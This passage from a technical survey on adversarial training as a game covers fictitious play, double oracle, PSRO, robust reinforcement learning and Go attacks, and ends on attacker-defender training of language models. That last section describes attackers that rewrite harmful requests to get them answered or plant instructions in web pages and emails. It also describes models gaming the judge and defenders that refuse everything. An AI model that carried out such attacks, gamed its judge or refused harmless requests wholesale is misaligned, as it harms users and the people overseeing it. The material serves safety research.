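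Other methods keep regret low whatever the opponent does. Multiplicative weights gives each strategy a probability and, after each round, lowers it more the worse the strategy would have done. It belongs to the follow the regularised leader family, in which a player minimises its cumulative loss plus a penalty $h$ that discourages putting all the probability on one strategy. *Cycles in adversarial regularized learning* (Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras, 2017) gives regret bounds for this family. With suitably decreasing step sizes, average regret over $T$ rounds falls like $1/\sqrt T$. In continuous time, average regret up to time $t$ is at most $(\max h-\min h)/t$, which for multiplicative weights with $n$ strategies is $(\ln n)/t$.

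### Why the current strategies keep circling

Mertikopoulos and colleagues also show that low regret says nothing about whether play settles down. The two-feature game makes this easy to see. Let the classifier rely on A with probability p, let the attacker corrupt A with probability q, and let both use multiplicative weights in continuous time:

$$\frac{d}{dt}\ln\frac{p}{1-p}=1-2q,\qquad \frac{d}{dt}\ln\frac{q}{1-q}=2p-1.$$

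The product $p(1-p)\,q(1-q)$ then never changes, because its logarithm changes at the rate

$$(1-2p)(1-2q)+(1-2q)(2p-1)=0.$$

The product reaches its maximum of 1/16 only at the equilibrium, p = q = 1/2. Players that start anywhere else have a smaller product and can never reach the equilibrium. If they start at p = 0.9 and q = 0.5, for example, p swings between 0.9 and 0.1 forever, and the classifier's worst-case error keeps returning to 0.9.

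Over the same period, the averages converge quickly. Integrating the first equation shows that the average of 1 − 2q equals the total change in ln(p/(1−p)) divided by t. Since p stays between 0.1 and 0.9, that change never exceeds 4.4, so the attacker's average is within 2.2/t of 1/2.

Mertikopoulos and colleagues prove that this happens for the whole family in continuous time, even if the two players use different penalties. If the game has an equilibrium in which each player uses all its strategies, almost every path returns arbitrarily close to its starting point infinitely often. The proof uses a conserved quantity like the product above. It also uses the fact that the dynamics preserve volume in the space of cumulative payoff differences, so a region of starting points cannot shrink to a single point. They also find that play in a zero-sum game can converge only if the game's equilibrium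 is unique and pure.

Discrete steps make play less stable. According to *Multiplicative Weights Update in Zero-Sum Games* (Bailey and Piliouras, 2018), the players move away from an equilibrium of this kind and towards the boundary, where some probabilities approach zero, even if their steps get smaller over time. As in the game xy, this happens because a straight step ends outside the closed curve that continuous play would follow.

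The averages can still converge during this drift if the steps are small enough to keep regret low. The last classifier may therefore be almost a pure strategy, with a worst-case error near 1, while a random draw from all the classifiers has an error near 1/2. Some methods make the last iterate converge as well. *Last-Iterate Convergence* (Daskalakis and Panageas, 2018) analyses one of them, a version for probabilities of the optimistic updates that stop the circling in the game xy.

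### How slow it can be, and where it fails

Robinson's proof implies that the gap shrinks at least as fast as $t^{-1/(m+n-2)}$ when the players have m and n strategies. For the two-feature game this is $t^{-1/2}$, the rate in the table above. With ten strategies each, it is only $t^{-1/18}$, and halving the bound takes 262,144 times as many rounds.

In 1959, Samuel Karlin conjectured that the gap always shrinks at the rate $t^{-1/2}$. Daskalakis and Pan disproved this in *A Counter-Example to Karlin's Strong Conjecture for Fictitious Play* (2014). Their example extends the two-feature game to n features, of which the classifier uses one and the attacker corrupts one. The gap in this game can shrink as slowly as $t^{-1/n}$, but only under the most harmful tie-breaking. With a fixed tie-breaking order, the same game converges at Karlin's rate.

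Fictitious play can converge slowly even when almost no ties occur. *Tie-breaking Agnostic Lower Bound for Fictitious Play* (Wang, 2025) constructs a game with ten strategies per player in which no ties occur after the first move, yet the gap to equilibrium after $t$ rounds shrinks no faster than $t^{-1/3}$. *Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play* (Abernethy, Lazarsfeld and Wibisono, 2026) gives games with a rate of $t^{-1/k}$ for every whole number $k$ from 2 upwards. The game for $k = 4$ has 20 strategies per player, and reducing the gap tenfold takes about 10,000 times as many rounds.

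These are specially constructed games, and nobody has shown that games between classifiers and attackers resemble them. But even at Karlin's rate, fictitious play takes a lot of computation for neural networks, because each round requires training a new network and computing a new attack. A few dozen rounds are too few for the theorem to guarantee much. The theorem also assumes finitely many strategies, but a network has a continuum of them. Later versions cover continuous losses over closed and bounded sets and allow slightly inaccurate best responses, but they still require something close to the best response over the whole set, which gradient descent on a deep network isn't guaranteed to find.

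Fictitious play may also never converge to an equilibrium if the game is not zero-sum. The lectures *Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* (2018) recount that Lloyd Shapley found such a case in 1964, a three-strategy variation on rock-paper-scissors. In one form of the game, the winner gets 1, the loser gets 0, and both get 0 in a tie. The players share an interest in avoiding ties, so their payoffs are not exact opposites.

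The difference comes from how fast the runs grow. In the table above, each of the classifier's later runs is eight rounds longer than the one before, so the latest run makes up a shrinking share of the history and the averages settle. In Shapley's game, the runs grow by a roughly constant factor, so the latest run always makes up a substantial share of the history and the averages keep cycling along with the moves.

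Neither Robinson's theorem nor the regret bound applies to joint training in which the attack network and the classifier have separate losses, as in Lee and colleagues' *Generative Adversarial Trainer*.

### The single non-robust feature again

Averaging also changes the outcome for the linear classifier whose weight kept changing sign. Its feature has a mean of 0.01, the attack budget is 0.02, and λ is 0.01. The equilibrium attack that Balcan and colleagues construct shifts the feature by −0.01, which brings its mean to zero.

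The attacker never plays this shift when it responds to a single classifier, because it always uses its full budget. But a history of full-budget attacks can have the same average. If three quarters of the past attacks shifted the feature by −0.02 and one quarter by +0.02, the average shift is

$$\tfrac34(-0.02)+\tfrac14(+0.02)=-0.01.$$

A classifier trained on that whole history sees a mean of zero, so its best weight is zero.

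Fictitious play moves towards this history. If a share s of the past attacks used −0.02, the classifier's best weight is 3 − 4s, and the attacker responds to the sign of the average past weight. Suppose play starts from the clean classifier, whose weight is +1, and the attacker moves first in each round. The weight then stays between −1 and +1 in the first four rounds, and between rounds 40 and 48 it only moves from −0.30 to +0.25. Under alternating best responses, it jumps between −1 and +3 forever. In this example, fictitious play improves the current classifier along with the average, because the penalty on large weights makes the classifier's best response change gradually as the history changes.

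Averaging the strategies from alternating best responses doesn't produce the equilibrium. The average of the classifiers −1 and +3 is +1, whose worst-case loss of 1.015 is lower than either classifier's but still above the equilibrium loss of 1. The average shift is zero instead of −0.01. The averages reach equilibrium only if the players respond to them during training.

This example uses a single feature and weights small enough that the hinge loss stays above zero, so only the feature's mean matters. With larger weights or many features, the classifier would also respond to the shape of the attacked data's distribution, and a mixture of two shifts would no longer be equivalent to their average.

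### Four procedures that people call averaging

**Mixing models' predictions** comes closest to what the theorem describes. If the defender draws one stored classifier at random for each input, its expected error under any attack is the average of the classifiers' errors, as the theorem requires. An ensemble that averages the classifiers' outputs is a different defender. If it averages predicted probabilities, its cross-entropy loss is no higher than the classifiers' average loss, again by Jensen's inequality, so the bound on the loss still holds, but the bound on the error rate does not. For example, if two of three classifiers fail on an input, a random draw is right a third of the time, but a majority vote is always wrong.

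**Averaging weights** produces a single new network. For a linear classifier with a convex loss, the averaged weights do at least as well as the mixture. But a deep network's loss is not convex in its weights, so the average of two good networks can be useless. For example, suppose a tiny network with two weights, a and b, computes abx from an input x. The weights (1, 1) and (−1, −1) both give x, but their average, (0, 0), gives 0 for every input. Picking one of the two networks at random would always give x. Running averages of weights did improve robustness in Pan's benchmark, probably because they combine similar networks from one training run, but the theorem doesn't explain that gain. Some language-model training also uses opponents whose weights are moving averages.

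**Training on accumulated past attacks** is the defender's half of fictitious play. Li, Vorobeychik and Chen proposed retraining a classifier repeatedly, adding new attacks to the training data each time. If the attacker eventually finds nothing new, the worst attack on the current classifier is already in the training data. Since losses are never negative, that attack's loss can't exceed the total loss on the stored attacks, which training has minimised. This bound may be very loose, however, and the process may take a very long time to stop. Robinson's theorem would apply only if the attacker also responded to all past classifiers, and it would then cover a random draw from those classifiers, not the last one. In the two-feature game, no amount of stored data helps a classifier that has to choose one feature.

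**Sampling a past opponent** means training against a randomly drawn past version instead of the average over all of them. Lu and Yan (2020), in *Algorithms in Multi-Agent Systems*, describe how Bansal and colleagues trained competing simulated robots against sampled older versions of their opponents so that behaviour would change less abruptly. If the draws are uniform, the gradient is on average the same as for the whole history. The method approximates fictitious play if both sides sample from the full history, train long enough to get close to a best response, and use a random draw from their own past versions at the end. In practice, developers usually use the latest version instead.

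### Mixing a fixed set of classifiers

Perdomo and Singer (2019), in *Robust Attacks against Multiple Classifiers*, study how well a random choice among classifiers can resist attack. The learner picks one of n already trained classifiers at random, and the attacker seeks perturbations of a single image that work against all such choices. Their algorithm starts with equal probabilities for the classifiers. In each round, the attacker finds the best perturbation against the current mixture, and a multiplicative weights update then shifts probability away from the classifiers that the perturbation fooled. After T rounds, the attacker draws at random from the T perturbations.

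Only the learner has to update gradually. An attacker that best responds to the current mixture in every round does at least as well as any fixed perturbation would have, so its regret is never positive. The gap is then at most the learner's regret divided by the number of rounds, T. Getting within δ of the equilibrium value takes on the order of $(\ln n)/\delta^2$ rounds, where n is the number of classifiers, so doubling a large n increases the number of rounds only slightly.

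The difficult step is finding the best response, which Perdomo and Singer show is NP-hard even for linear classifiers with two classes when the number of classifiers grows with the input dimension. Their practical method runs PGD on a weighted sum of losses. For linear classifiers, it provably comes close to the best response if some perturbation within the budget fools every classifier.

They report that such a perturbation often exists. If one perturbation fools all the stored classifiers, every mixture of them has an error of 1 on that image. Averaging over past defenders can therefore help only when they fail on different perturbations, as they do in the two-feature game. Classifiers trained in successive rounds on the same data may well fail on the same perturbations.

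Chen and colleagues studied the defender's version of the problem in 2017. According to Perdomo and Singer, Chen's group assumes a procedure that finds an approximately optimal solution for any weighted mixture of objectives, and uses it to build a random choice among solutions that is approximately optimal for the worst objective. If each objective is the loss under one attack, ordinary training on weighted mixtures of attacks can produce a robust mixture of classifiers, even when the loss isn't convex. The guarantee covers only the attacks included in the mixtures, and it holds only if training finds an approximately optimal solution every time.

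### Fictitious play against universal perturbations

*Playing the Game of Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (Pérolat, Malinowski and colleagues, 2018) applied fictitious play to image classifiers. A universal perturbation is a single pattern that the attacker adds to every image. Each attack can therefore be stored as one picture, so keeping the whole history takes little storage.

In the exact version, the attacker looks for the pattern that causes the highest average loss across all past classifiers. The new classifier minimises its average loss over the clean data and all past patterns. At the end, the defender draws one of its classifiers at random. Since that would require keeping every network in memory, Pérolat and colleagues replace the collection with one network. It minimises the average of the training losses that the separate classifiers would have had:

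$$\frac{1}{n+1}\sum_{i=0}^{n}L_i(f),$$

where $L_0$ is the loss on clean images and $L_i$ is the average loss over the clean images and the first i − 1 patterns.

This loss favours old data, because the clean images and the early patterns appear in almost every term. After ten rounds, the clean images have a weight of 36% and the newest stored pattern has less than 1%. The attacker also now computes each pattern against only the current network. The procedure has become retraining on accumulated attacks, and Robinson's theorem no longer covers it.

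They tested it on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (a similar set with 100 classes) and ImageNet, with budgets of 16, 8 and 24 brightness levels out of 255. The classifier trained for 5,000 or 10,000 steps between new patterns, and the attacker took 10,000 or 20,000 steps to compute each one. After every round, they measured accuracy under a pattern the network had not trained on, which is a fairer test than using the stored patterns.

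The comparison on CIFAR-10 included ordinary training and adversarial training in the style of Mądry and colleagues, which computes a separate perturbation for each image. In the paper's plots, ordinary training had the highest accuracy on clean images, followed closely by fictitious play and then adversarial training. Under a new universal pattern, fictitious play did best, ordinary training did poorly, and adversarial training gave no robustness. On CIFAR-100, the network trained with fictitious play was almost as accurate under attack as on clean images.

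Pérolat and colleagues also trained against adversarial patches, which were discs covering part of the image. Their diameter was 40% of the image on CIFAR-100 and 50% on ImageNet. Fictitious play again made the network more robust than ordinary training did, but the experiment included no other comparison.

The failure of adversarial training is surprising, because a network that resisted every perturbation within the budget would also resist universal patterns, which apply one such perturbation to every image. Pérolat and colleagues attribute the failure to the unusually large budget, so adversarial training was probably a weak baseline here.

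The experiment also doesn't show whether keeping the earlier patterns helped. Of the three networks, only the one trained with fictitious play was trained on universal patterns, which could account for the whole difference. Pérolat and colleagues considered adversarial training with universal patterns but rejected it because it would need a new pattern for every batch. They could have used less computation by generating one pattern per round, as they already did, and training only on the latest one. If that network had become vulnerable to the early patterns again, the advantage of keeping them would have been clear.

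## Training against a population of opponents

Fictitious play gives every past opponent the same weight, even if some are weak or nearly identical. The double oracle algorithm also keeps past opponents, but it calculates how much weight to give each one. *Planning in the Presence of Cost Functions Controlled by an Adversary* (McMahan, Gordon and Blum, 2003) introduced the algorithm to plan a robot's route past sensors that an opponent has hidden.

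### The double oracle algorithm

An oracle here is any procedure that finds a best response to a given mixed strategy. Each side starts with one arbitrary strategy, and every round has three steps:

1. Solve the small game in which both sides may use only the strategies they have found so far. The solution is a mixed strategy p for the defender and q for the attacker.
2. Search the full game for the defender's best response to q and the attacker's best response to p.
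3. Add both responses to the strategies found so far. If neither is new, stop.

The two responses also show how far p and q are from equilibrium, because the equilibrium loss V always lies between the losses they produce:

$$\min_u f(u,q)\;\le\;V\;\le\;\max_v f(p,v).$$

The difference between the two outer numbers is the duality gap, and the algorithm can also stop once this gap is small enough. If there are finitely many strategies, the algorithm eventually has no new ones to add. Neither side then has a better reply in the full game, so p and q are a Nash equilibrium.

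In rock-paper-scissors, let the defender's loss be 1 when it loses, −1 when it wins and 0 in a draw. If both sides start with rock, the algorithm runs as follows:

| Round | Strategies each side has found | Solution of the small game | Best response | Duality gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rock | Rock | Paper | 2 |
| 2 | Rock, paper | Paper | Scissors | 2 |
| 3 | Rock, paper, scissors | One third each | Nothing gains | 0 |

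Alternating best responses would also go from rock to paper to scissors, but would then return to rock. The double oracle still has all three strategies in round 3, so it can compute the right mixture. It also solves the two-feature game in three rounds, whereas fictitious play only approaches the solution slowly.

Rock-paper-scissors also shows the algorithm's main weakness. The equilibrium uses every strategy, so the algorithm has to find them all, and the gap does not shrink until it has. In a ten-feature version of the two-feature game, the classifier uses all ten features equally often at equilibrium and has an error of 1/10. If both sides keep an existing strategy whenever it is as good as a new one, the double oracle reaches this equilibrium in round 19. Until then, the classifier's worst-case error runs 1, 1, 1/2, 1, 1/3, 1, 1/4 and so on. It keeps returning to 1 because the classifier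 relies entirely on any new feature that no known attack corrupts, so stopping in one of those rounds would leave a defender no better than the first one.

Many games can be solved using only a few of their strategies. In one test by McMahan and his co-authors, a robot crossed a map of 135 by 113 cells, and the opponent could choose among 92 sensor placements. The double oracle solved this game in 30 rounds, which took 18.3 seconds. Solving the whole game at once took 8,713 seconds, partly because the computer ran low on memory. But in some games with many moves, the number of rounds the double oracle takes grows exponentially with the size of the game.

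### From exact responses to trained policies

*A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) extended the double oracle to policies, the rules a player uses to choose its actions. Its method, policy-space response oracles (PSRO), replaces the exact best response with one learned through reinforcement learning, in which a neural network improves its policy by trial and error.

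PSRO keeps a population of trained policies for each side. It simulates games between every defender and every attacker, records the average results in a table, and uses the table to calculate a mixture over each population. It then trains a new policy for each side against opponents drawn from the other side's mixture. Finally, it adds the new policies to the populations and simulates more games to fill in their results in the table.

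PSRO leaves open how to choose the mixture, and several familiar procedures are special cases:

| Opponents that a new policy trains against | Resulting procedure |
|---|---|
| The latest one only | Alternating best response |
| All past ones equally | Fictitious play |
| The equilibrium mixture of past ones | Double oracle |
| One that is still learning | Joint training of both sides |

Lanctot and colleagues see drawbacks in both fictitious play and the double oracle. Fictitious play does not take into account how the policies perform, so it can keep producing the same responses. The double oracle trains only against policies in the equilibrium mixture, so a new policy never learns to handle situations those opponents do not create. As a compromise, the researchers give each of the K policies in a population a probability of at least γ/K, where γ sets the amount of exploration.

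Reinforcement learning rarely finds an exact best response, which makes the stopping rule less reliable. If training stops because neither new policy gains anything, and each true best response would do better than the corresponding new policy by at most δ, then the duality gap is at most 2δ, but nobody knows δ for a neural network.

The computation also grows with the population. Each new policy may have to learn basic skills from scratch. With K policies on each side, the table has K² pairings, so going from 20 to 21 policies adds 41 pairings, each of which needs many simulated games. Lanctot and colleagues therefore describe a version that trains a fixed number of policies in parallel, using slightly outdated copies of one another. This saves time but follows PSRO less exactly. Researchers are still trying to reduce the computation, for example in *Simulation-Free PSRO* (2026) and *Sample-Efficient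 Policy Space Response Oracles with Joint Experience Best Response* (2026).

### Who should be in the population

The population that takes the least compute to build consists of past checkpoints of the attacker, which need storage but no extra training. Including them helps keep the defender from forgetting how to handle earlier attacks. However, neighbouring checkpoints are often almost identical. All the checkpoints also come from a single training run, so the population lacks any attack that the run never produced.

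Training against several attackers at once prevents forgetting only if the attackers remain different from one another. If the defender concentrates on one of them, the others can then exploit whatever the defender neglects. But the attackers can all adapt to the current defender, and nothing makes them keep using attacks that have stopped working. In the two-feature game, attackers that play exact best responses would all corrupt the feature the classifier currently uses, so training against a hundred of them would produce the same cycle as training against one.

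Rewarding attackers for diversity encourages them to stay different, but they may earn the reward through differences that do not matter to the defender, such as two routes to the same weakness. The reward also means the game is no longer zero-sum.

Some populations include specialists, such as the "exploiter" agents used to train AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft II at grandmaster level. According to *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations* (Vinitsky, Du and colleagues, 2020), these agents fine-tune against the main program to stop it from developing exploitable strategies. An attacker can also train against a population of defenders, as OpenAI's GPT-Red does.

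How the defender samples its opponents also matters. If a population for the two-feature game has nine attackers that corrupt A and one that corrupts B, a classifier that samples them uniformly and learns in small steps ends up relying entirely on B. Its average training error is then only 0.1, but its worst-case error is 1.

Prioritised sampling draws an attacker more often when it does more damage to the current defender. Let p again be the probability that the classifier relies on A. Each attacker that corrupts A then causes an error of p, and the one that corrupts B causes an error of 1 − p. If the sampling probabilities are proportional to these errors, the classifier settles where

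$$9p=1-p,$$

which gives p = 0.1 and a worst-case error of 0.9. Squaring the errors before sampling moves the classifier to p = 0.25 and lowers the worst-case error to 0.75. Stronger prioritisation brings it closer to the minimum of 0.5, but the classifier then trains mostly against whichever attacker is currently worst, so it has to take small steps to avoid cycling. The double oracle does not have this problem with duplicates. Its equilibrium gives half the total weight to attacks on A, however many attackers use them.

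### One learned attacker or several

Vinitsky and colleagues illustrate the case for several attackers with a robot that walks east while an attacker produces wind from the north or south. If the wind always comes from the north, the robot learns to lean north and may fall over when the wind stops. If the attacker randomly changes the wind's direction at every moment, the gusts roughly cancel out. The robot needs to learn to expect a strong, steady wind from either side, and training against several attackers can teach it this.

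The experiments used three simulated robots, Hopper, Half-Cheetah and Ant, which learn to move forward. The attacker adds its own commands to the robot's, and each added command is limited to a quarter of the robot's maximum. Each run through the simulation uses one attacker, drawn uniformly at random from the population. Total experience is the same for every population size, so each attacker in a larger population gets less of it. The attackers get no reward for diversity and differ only because they start from different random weights and learn from different samples.

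Robots trained against one attacker did well against it but far worse against attackers from other training runs. Robots trained against three attackers did well against both their own attackers and those from other runs. This shows that training with one attacker can produce a narrow defence, but it is weaker evidence about the worst case, because the attackers from other runs had learned to defeat other robots. The groups of three may also have been weaker because their members had less experience.

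Vinitsky and colleagues also tested the robots without an attacker, in simulations with altered friction and mass. The table shows the average reward over ten training runs on test settings they had not used to tune the method. "Randomised physics" means training with randomly varied friction and mass instead of an attacker.

| Robot | No attacker | One attacker | Three attackers | Five attackers | Randomised physics |
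|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 472 | 913 | 1,598 | 1,565 | 1,636 |
| Half-Cheetah | 5,592 | 5,664 | 6,046 | 6,406 | 3,656 |
| Ant | 2,908 | 3,206 | 3,272 | 3,203 | 3,613 |

The better of the two populations raised the reward by 75% on Hopper, 13% on Half-Cheetah and 2% on Ant, compared with training against one attacker. These figures measure how well the robots cope with unfamiliar physics, which is useful in practice but differs from exploitability. On Hopper, performance peaked at three attackers and began to fall with larger populations. Vinitsky and colleagues suspect that each attacker had too little experience in the larger populations, but they did not test this. They also leave open whether several attackers help because they approximate a mixed equilibrium or just because one of them is more likely to be strong.

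A single learned attacker achieved more in a different setting. In *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021), the attacker can change the robot's observations within a fixed limit, but not the world itself. When the robot's policy is fixed, the attacker faces an ordinary reinforcement learning problem in which its reward is the negative of the robot's. It can therefore learn by watching the robot act, without access to the robot's network.

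The robot's problem is harder because it cannot be sure of its true situation. In a small grid world, an attacker that shifted the robot's observed position by one cell could make it walk into a trap repeatedly, even though the robot's policy was perfect without an attack. A policy that remembered earlier observations avoided almost all of the damage, so Zhang and colleagues also tested robots with memory.

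They updated the robot and the attacker in turn, once each. They then attacked the finished robot with six kinds of attack, including new attackers trained against that robot. The table shows the lowest average reward that any attack produced. For each method, they trained 21 robots and reported the one with median robustness. The smoothness penalty is an earlier defence that discourages a policy from reacting strongly to small changes in its observations.

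| Robot | No defence | One attacker | One attacker, with memory | Smoothness penalty only | One attacker, memory and penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 636 | 976 | 1,224 | 1,076 | 1,772 |
| Walker2d | 1,086 | 2,213 | 3,219 | 2,908 | 3,239 |
| Ant | −872 | 33 | 716 | 2,511 | 3,765 |
| Half-Cheetah | −660 | 2,170 | 2,485 | 3,028 | 4,806 |

Training with one attacker improved the worst result on all four robots, even though the tests included newly trained attackers. The smoothness penalty did better than attacker training without memory in every case. (The paper's table shows this, although its text gives the opposite ranking for Hopper and Walker2d.) Combining the penalty with attacker training worked best, but an attack still cut Hopper's reward from 3,291 to 1,772.

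The two experiments do not directly contradict each other, because their attackers have different powers and their tests measure different things. Zhang and colleagues did not train against a population, so it is unclear whether more attackers would have improved their results further.

### How much training an attacker needs

In *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training*, Czempin and Gleave (2022) measured how long a new attacker has to train before it beats a finished defender. They compared defenders trained against populations of opponents with defenders trained through self-play, in which a policy plays against itself. They trained every opponent in a population for as many steps as the defender, so each opponent's experience did not shrink as the population grew, unlike in Vinitsky and colleagues' work.

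One of their two games was Laser Tag, in which two players move around a grid and score by hitting each other with a light beam. Czempin and Gleave trained each of five defenders for 25 million steps, froze it, and then trained three attackers against it for up to 50 million steps. They counted an attack as successful once the attacker's average score rose above zero.

Attackers needed fewer than 15 million steps on average to beat defenders trained by self-play. Training defenders against populations of 20, 40, 60 and 80 opponents generally raised this number, though the results were noisy. The gains became smaller as the population grew, while the amount of experience needed for training kept rising in proportion to its size. Training with 80 opponents takes 81 times as much experience as the defender's own training, and attackers needed almost twice as many steps to beat the resulting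 defenders as they did against self-play.

With further attacker training, the self-play defenders ended up looking more robust than the population-trained ones. The attackers kept improving against the population-trained defenders and eventually won on average, but their average performance against self-play defenders declined after about 20 million steps. Czempin and Gleave attribute the decline to unstable attacker training. A real attacker could keep its best checkpoint, so the time to first success is the more meaningful measure. The averages also don't show how much results differed between runs, since some self-play defenders were hard to beat from the start.

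In the other game, Simple Push, one player knows which of two landmarks is the real target, and the other has to work it out from the first player's behaviour. Czempin and Gleave tried to make the uninformed player robust. Their attack worked only after they added a channel that let the players send each other meaningless messages, which gave the attacker another way to confuse its opponent.

In Simple Push, training against populations of 2, 4, 8 or 16 opponents made the defender clearly more robust than self-play did, with no visible difference between the population sizes. Attackers had to train for at least as long as the defender before they could beat it. Czempin and Gleave suggest that Simple Push allows only a few broad strategies, whereas Laser Tag allows many more variations. The required population size may therefore depend more on how many distinct strategies a game has than on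 how much the players can observe. But the smallest population tested in Laser Tag had 20 opponents, so a much smaller one might have worked nearly as well.

### Keeping old attacks in training at the scale of Go

Tseng and colleagues ran a much larger test on KataGo, with nine rounds of training. In each round the defender played only the latest attacker, though its training data retained games against the earlier ones, so this was not a full population method. Each attacker started from the previous one. All nine relied on ring-shaped groups and differed mainly in the ring's size and position and in the stones inside it. A human can defend against all of them in much the same way, but the program did not generalise smoothly from one variation to the next.

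The final defender beat the first eight attackers but often lost to the ninth and to a freshly trained attacker. A second new attacker, which started from the original attack program, won 91% of games when the defender searched 512 positions per move. Its total training used 9% as much computing power as the defender's. Both new attackers failed when the defender searched many more positions per move.

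The nine rounds helped more when KataGo searched more positions per move. At 256 positions, the first new attacker was winning over 60% of games after 500 GPU-days, sooner than the original attacker had learned to beat the undefended program. At 4,096 positions, the new attacker rarely won, whereas the original had nearly always beaten the undefended program. The defence also weakened KataGo in ordinary play, where the undefended version won 66% of games against it when both searched 4,096 positions.

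KataGo's developers had meanwhile been adding positions from known attacks to the program's regular training. By December 2023, their network no longer lost to the original attack. Tseng and colleagues trained two new attackers against this network, one that used a ring and one that tricked the program into giving away two stones. The developers added positions from both, and Tseng and colleagues then trained a third attacker against the network from May 2024. These are the attackers' win rates:

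| Attacker | Positions searched by KataGo per move | December 2023 network | May 2024 network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring attack | 4,096 | 65% | 3% |
| Two-stone attack | 512 | 91% | 0% |
| Later attack with a larger ring | 65,536 | 35% | 56% |

This small cross-round table does not show cycling. The attacks that the developers had added to the training stayed weak, but a new third attack worked on both networks. Training it from an existing attacker took a further 293 GPU-days. However, attack positions made up well under 1% of the starting positions in KataGo's self-play, so heavier training on them might have achieved more.

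Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is part of the problem, because a program that only plays copies of itself may never have to correct a mistake that both players make. To check whether KataGo's network architecture was responsible instead, they trained a Go program with a vision transformer, a different kind of network. A fine-tuned attacker still beat this program in 78% of games using a ring-shaped group. This makes self-play a more likely cause, but another property the two networks share could explain the result.

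### Lower exploitability or a longer list of known attacks

A defender can learn to resist more attacks without becoming less exploitable. In the ten-feature game, suppose the population contains attackers that corrupt three of the features. A classifier that relies on a fourth has a training error of 0, but a new attacker can corrupt that feature and raise the error to 1. Adding attackers against six more features leaves the worst-case error at 1, because the classifier can still rely on the one feature that no attacker in the population corrupts. The classifier has to spread its choices across features only when the population covers all ten, and its worst-case error can then fall to 1/10.

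The Go results resemble the middle of this process. Known attacks stopped working, but training kept finding others with a high win rate. A longer list of known attacks can still be valuable if each new attack takes more effort to find than the last. Czempin and Gleave measured such an increase in Laser Tag, and Tseng and colleagues found one at high levels of search. In the nine rounds of Go training, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computing power as learning to resist them, so a way to generate varied attacks with less computing power would help the defender most. Tseng and colleagues suggest this, as well as PSRO.

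Keeping several defenders could also help. The double oracle's guarantee applies to a defender drawn at random from the equilibrium mixture, but Vinitsky, Czempin and Tseng, with their colleagues, each tested a single final policy. A single policy can match such a mixture only if it can randomise between whole strategies, and a policy without memory cannot pick a strategy at the start of a game and stick to it.

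The experiments do not show whether diversity itself lowers exploitability. Vinitsky and colleagues kept the total training experience equal but did not train new attackers against the finished robots. Czempin and Gleave trained new attackers, but their populations had up to 81 times as much experience as self-play. A fairer comparison would train one defender against a single strong attacker and another against a varied population, with the same total computing power for each, then train new attackers against both defenders.

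## Language models trained as attacker and defender

When both players are language models, the attacker writes text instead of changing pixels. It may rewrite a harmful request so that the defender answers it, or plant an instruction in a web page, email or file that the defender will read. The defender responds, and a judge scores the exchange. The judge is usually another language model or a classifier, but it can be a simple program if the rule is easy to check. Reinforcement learning then makes one or both players more likely to produce high-scoring outputs.

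The attackers in this section learn from scores rather than the defender's gradients, so gradient masking would not stop them. Both sides can exploit the judge by producing text that scores well without being a better attack or answer. A defender can also become safe by refusing everything. To prevent this, most of these methods mix in harmless requests, and some reward the attacker for disguising a harmless request so that the defender refuses it.

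The simplest arrangement keeps the attacker frozen and trains only the defender. In alternating training, each side learns while the other is frozen. This comes close to alternating best response if the phases are long, and resembles joint training, in which both sides learn simultaneously, if they last only a few steps. A single model can also play both roles, with different instructions for each.

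Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, tested LifelongSA, a method with long training phases. It trains the attacker and defender in turn for two rounds, retraining the defender from scratch each time. The resulting defender complied with 0.1% of the harmful prompts in WildJailbreak, a collection of jailbreaks, but answered only 11.2% of the harmless ones. The low attack success rate is therefore weak evidence about whether long phases produce a useful defence.

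### One model in both roles

*Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) presents Self-RedTeam, a method in which one model plays both attacker and defender. The attacker rewrites a harmful or harmless request, and the defender sees only the rewritten prompt. Each reasons before writing, and the other cannot see that reasoning.

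Liu and colleagues treat training the attacker and defender as a zero-sum game. A reward model scores each exchange between −1 and 1, and the defender tries to raise the score while the attacker tries to lower it. They prove that if a plain refusal scores exactly zero, then at a Nash equilibrium the defender's response to every possible prompt scores at least zero, which they count as safe.

The result follows in two steps. Let V be the average score at equilibrium. The defender could always refuse and score zero, so V cannot be negative. The attacker could switch to any single prompt y, and at equilibrium this cannot push the score below V. For every prompt y, therefore,

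$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(y,\pi_D^*(y))\big]\;\ge\;V\;\ge\;0,$$

where $\pi_D^*$ is the defender's equilibrium strategy. This even covers prompts that the attacker never writes at equilibrium. But if the defender's responses are random, only their average score is guaranteed. A defender that scores 1 on 90% of its responses and −1 on the rest averages 0.8. "Safe" also means safe according to the reward model, and the theorem does not show that training reaches an equilibrium. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that reaching one exactly is difficult in practice.

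A language model defender has an advantage that the classifier in the two-feature game lacked, because it reads the prompt before it answers and can respond to each prompt separately. The classifier had to choose a feature before it knew which one the attacker had corrupted. If a prompt has a best response, that response stays the best however often the attacker uses the prompt, so an ideal defender would have no reason to switch back and forth between responses.

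Real defenders fall short of this because all their responses depend on the same weights, so learning to resist one prompt can change the response to another. Some prompts are also ambiguous. Suppose the attacker can disguise both harmful and harmless requests as the same prompt. If the defender refuses it, the attacker does best to use it only for harmless requests. The defender should then answer it, but once it does, the attacker does best to use it only for harmful requests, and the defender should refuse again. This is the same cycle as in the two-feature game, and it can occur whenever the right response depends on an intention that the prompt does not reveal.

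Using one set of weights for both roles saves computing power but creates a conflict between them. In the game xy, if both players shared a single number, their updates would cancel and the number would never change. A language model can separate the roles to some extent because it gets different instructions for each. Liu and colleagues also found it critical to normalise the rewards separately for each role. Paulus and colleagues still object that a model able to write harmful attacks on request is necessarily an unsafe defender.

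### Separate models with goals that are not quite opposite

Paulus and colleagues at Meta developed AdvGame, which trains separate attacker and defender models at the same time. They argue that a zero-sum game makes the attacker's task too easy, because the attacker could win by making the defender produce gibberish, which is neither a helpful answer nor a good refusal.

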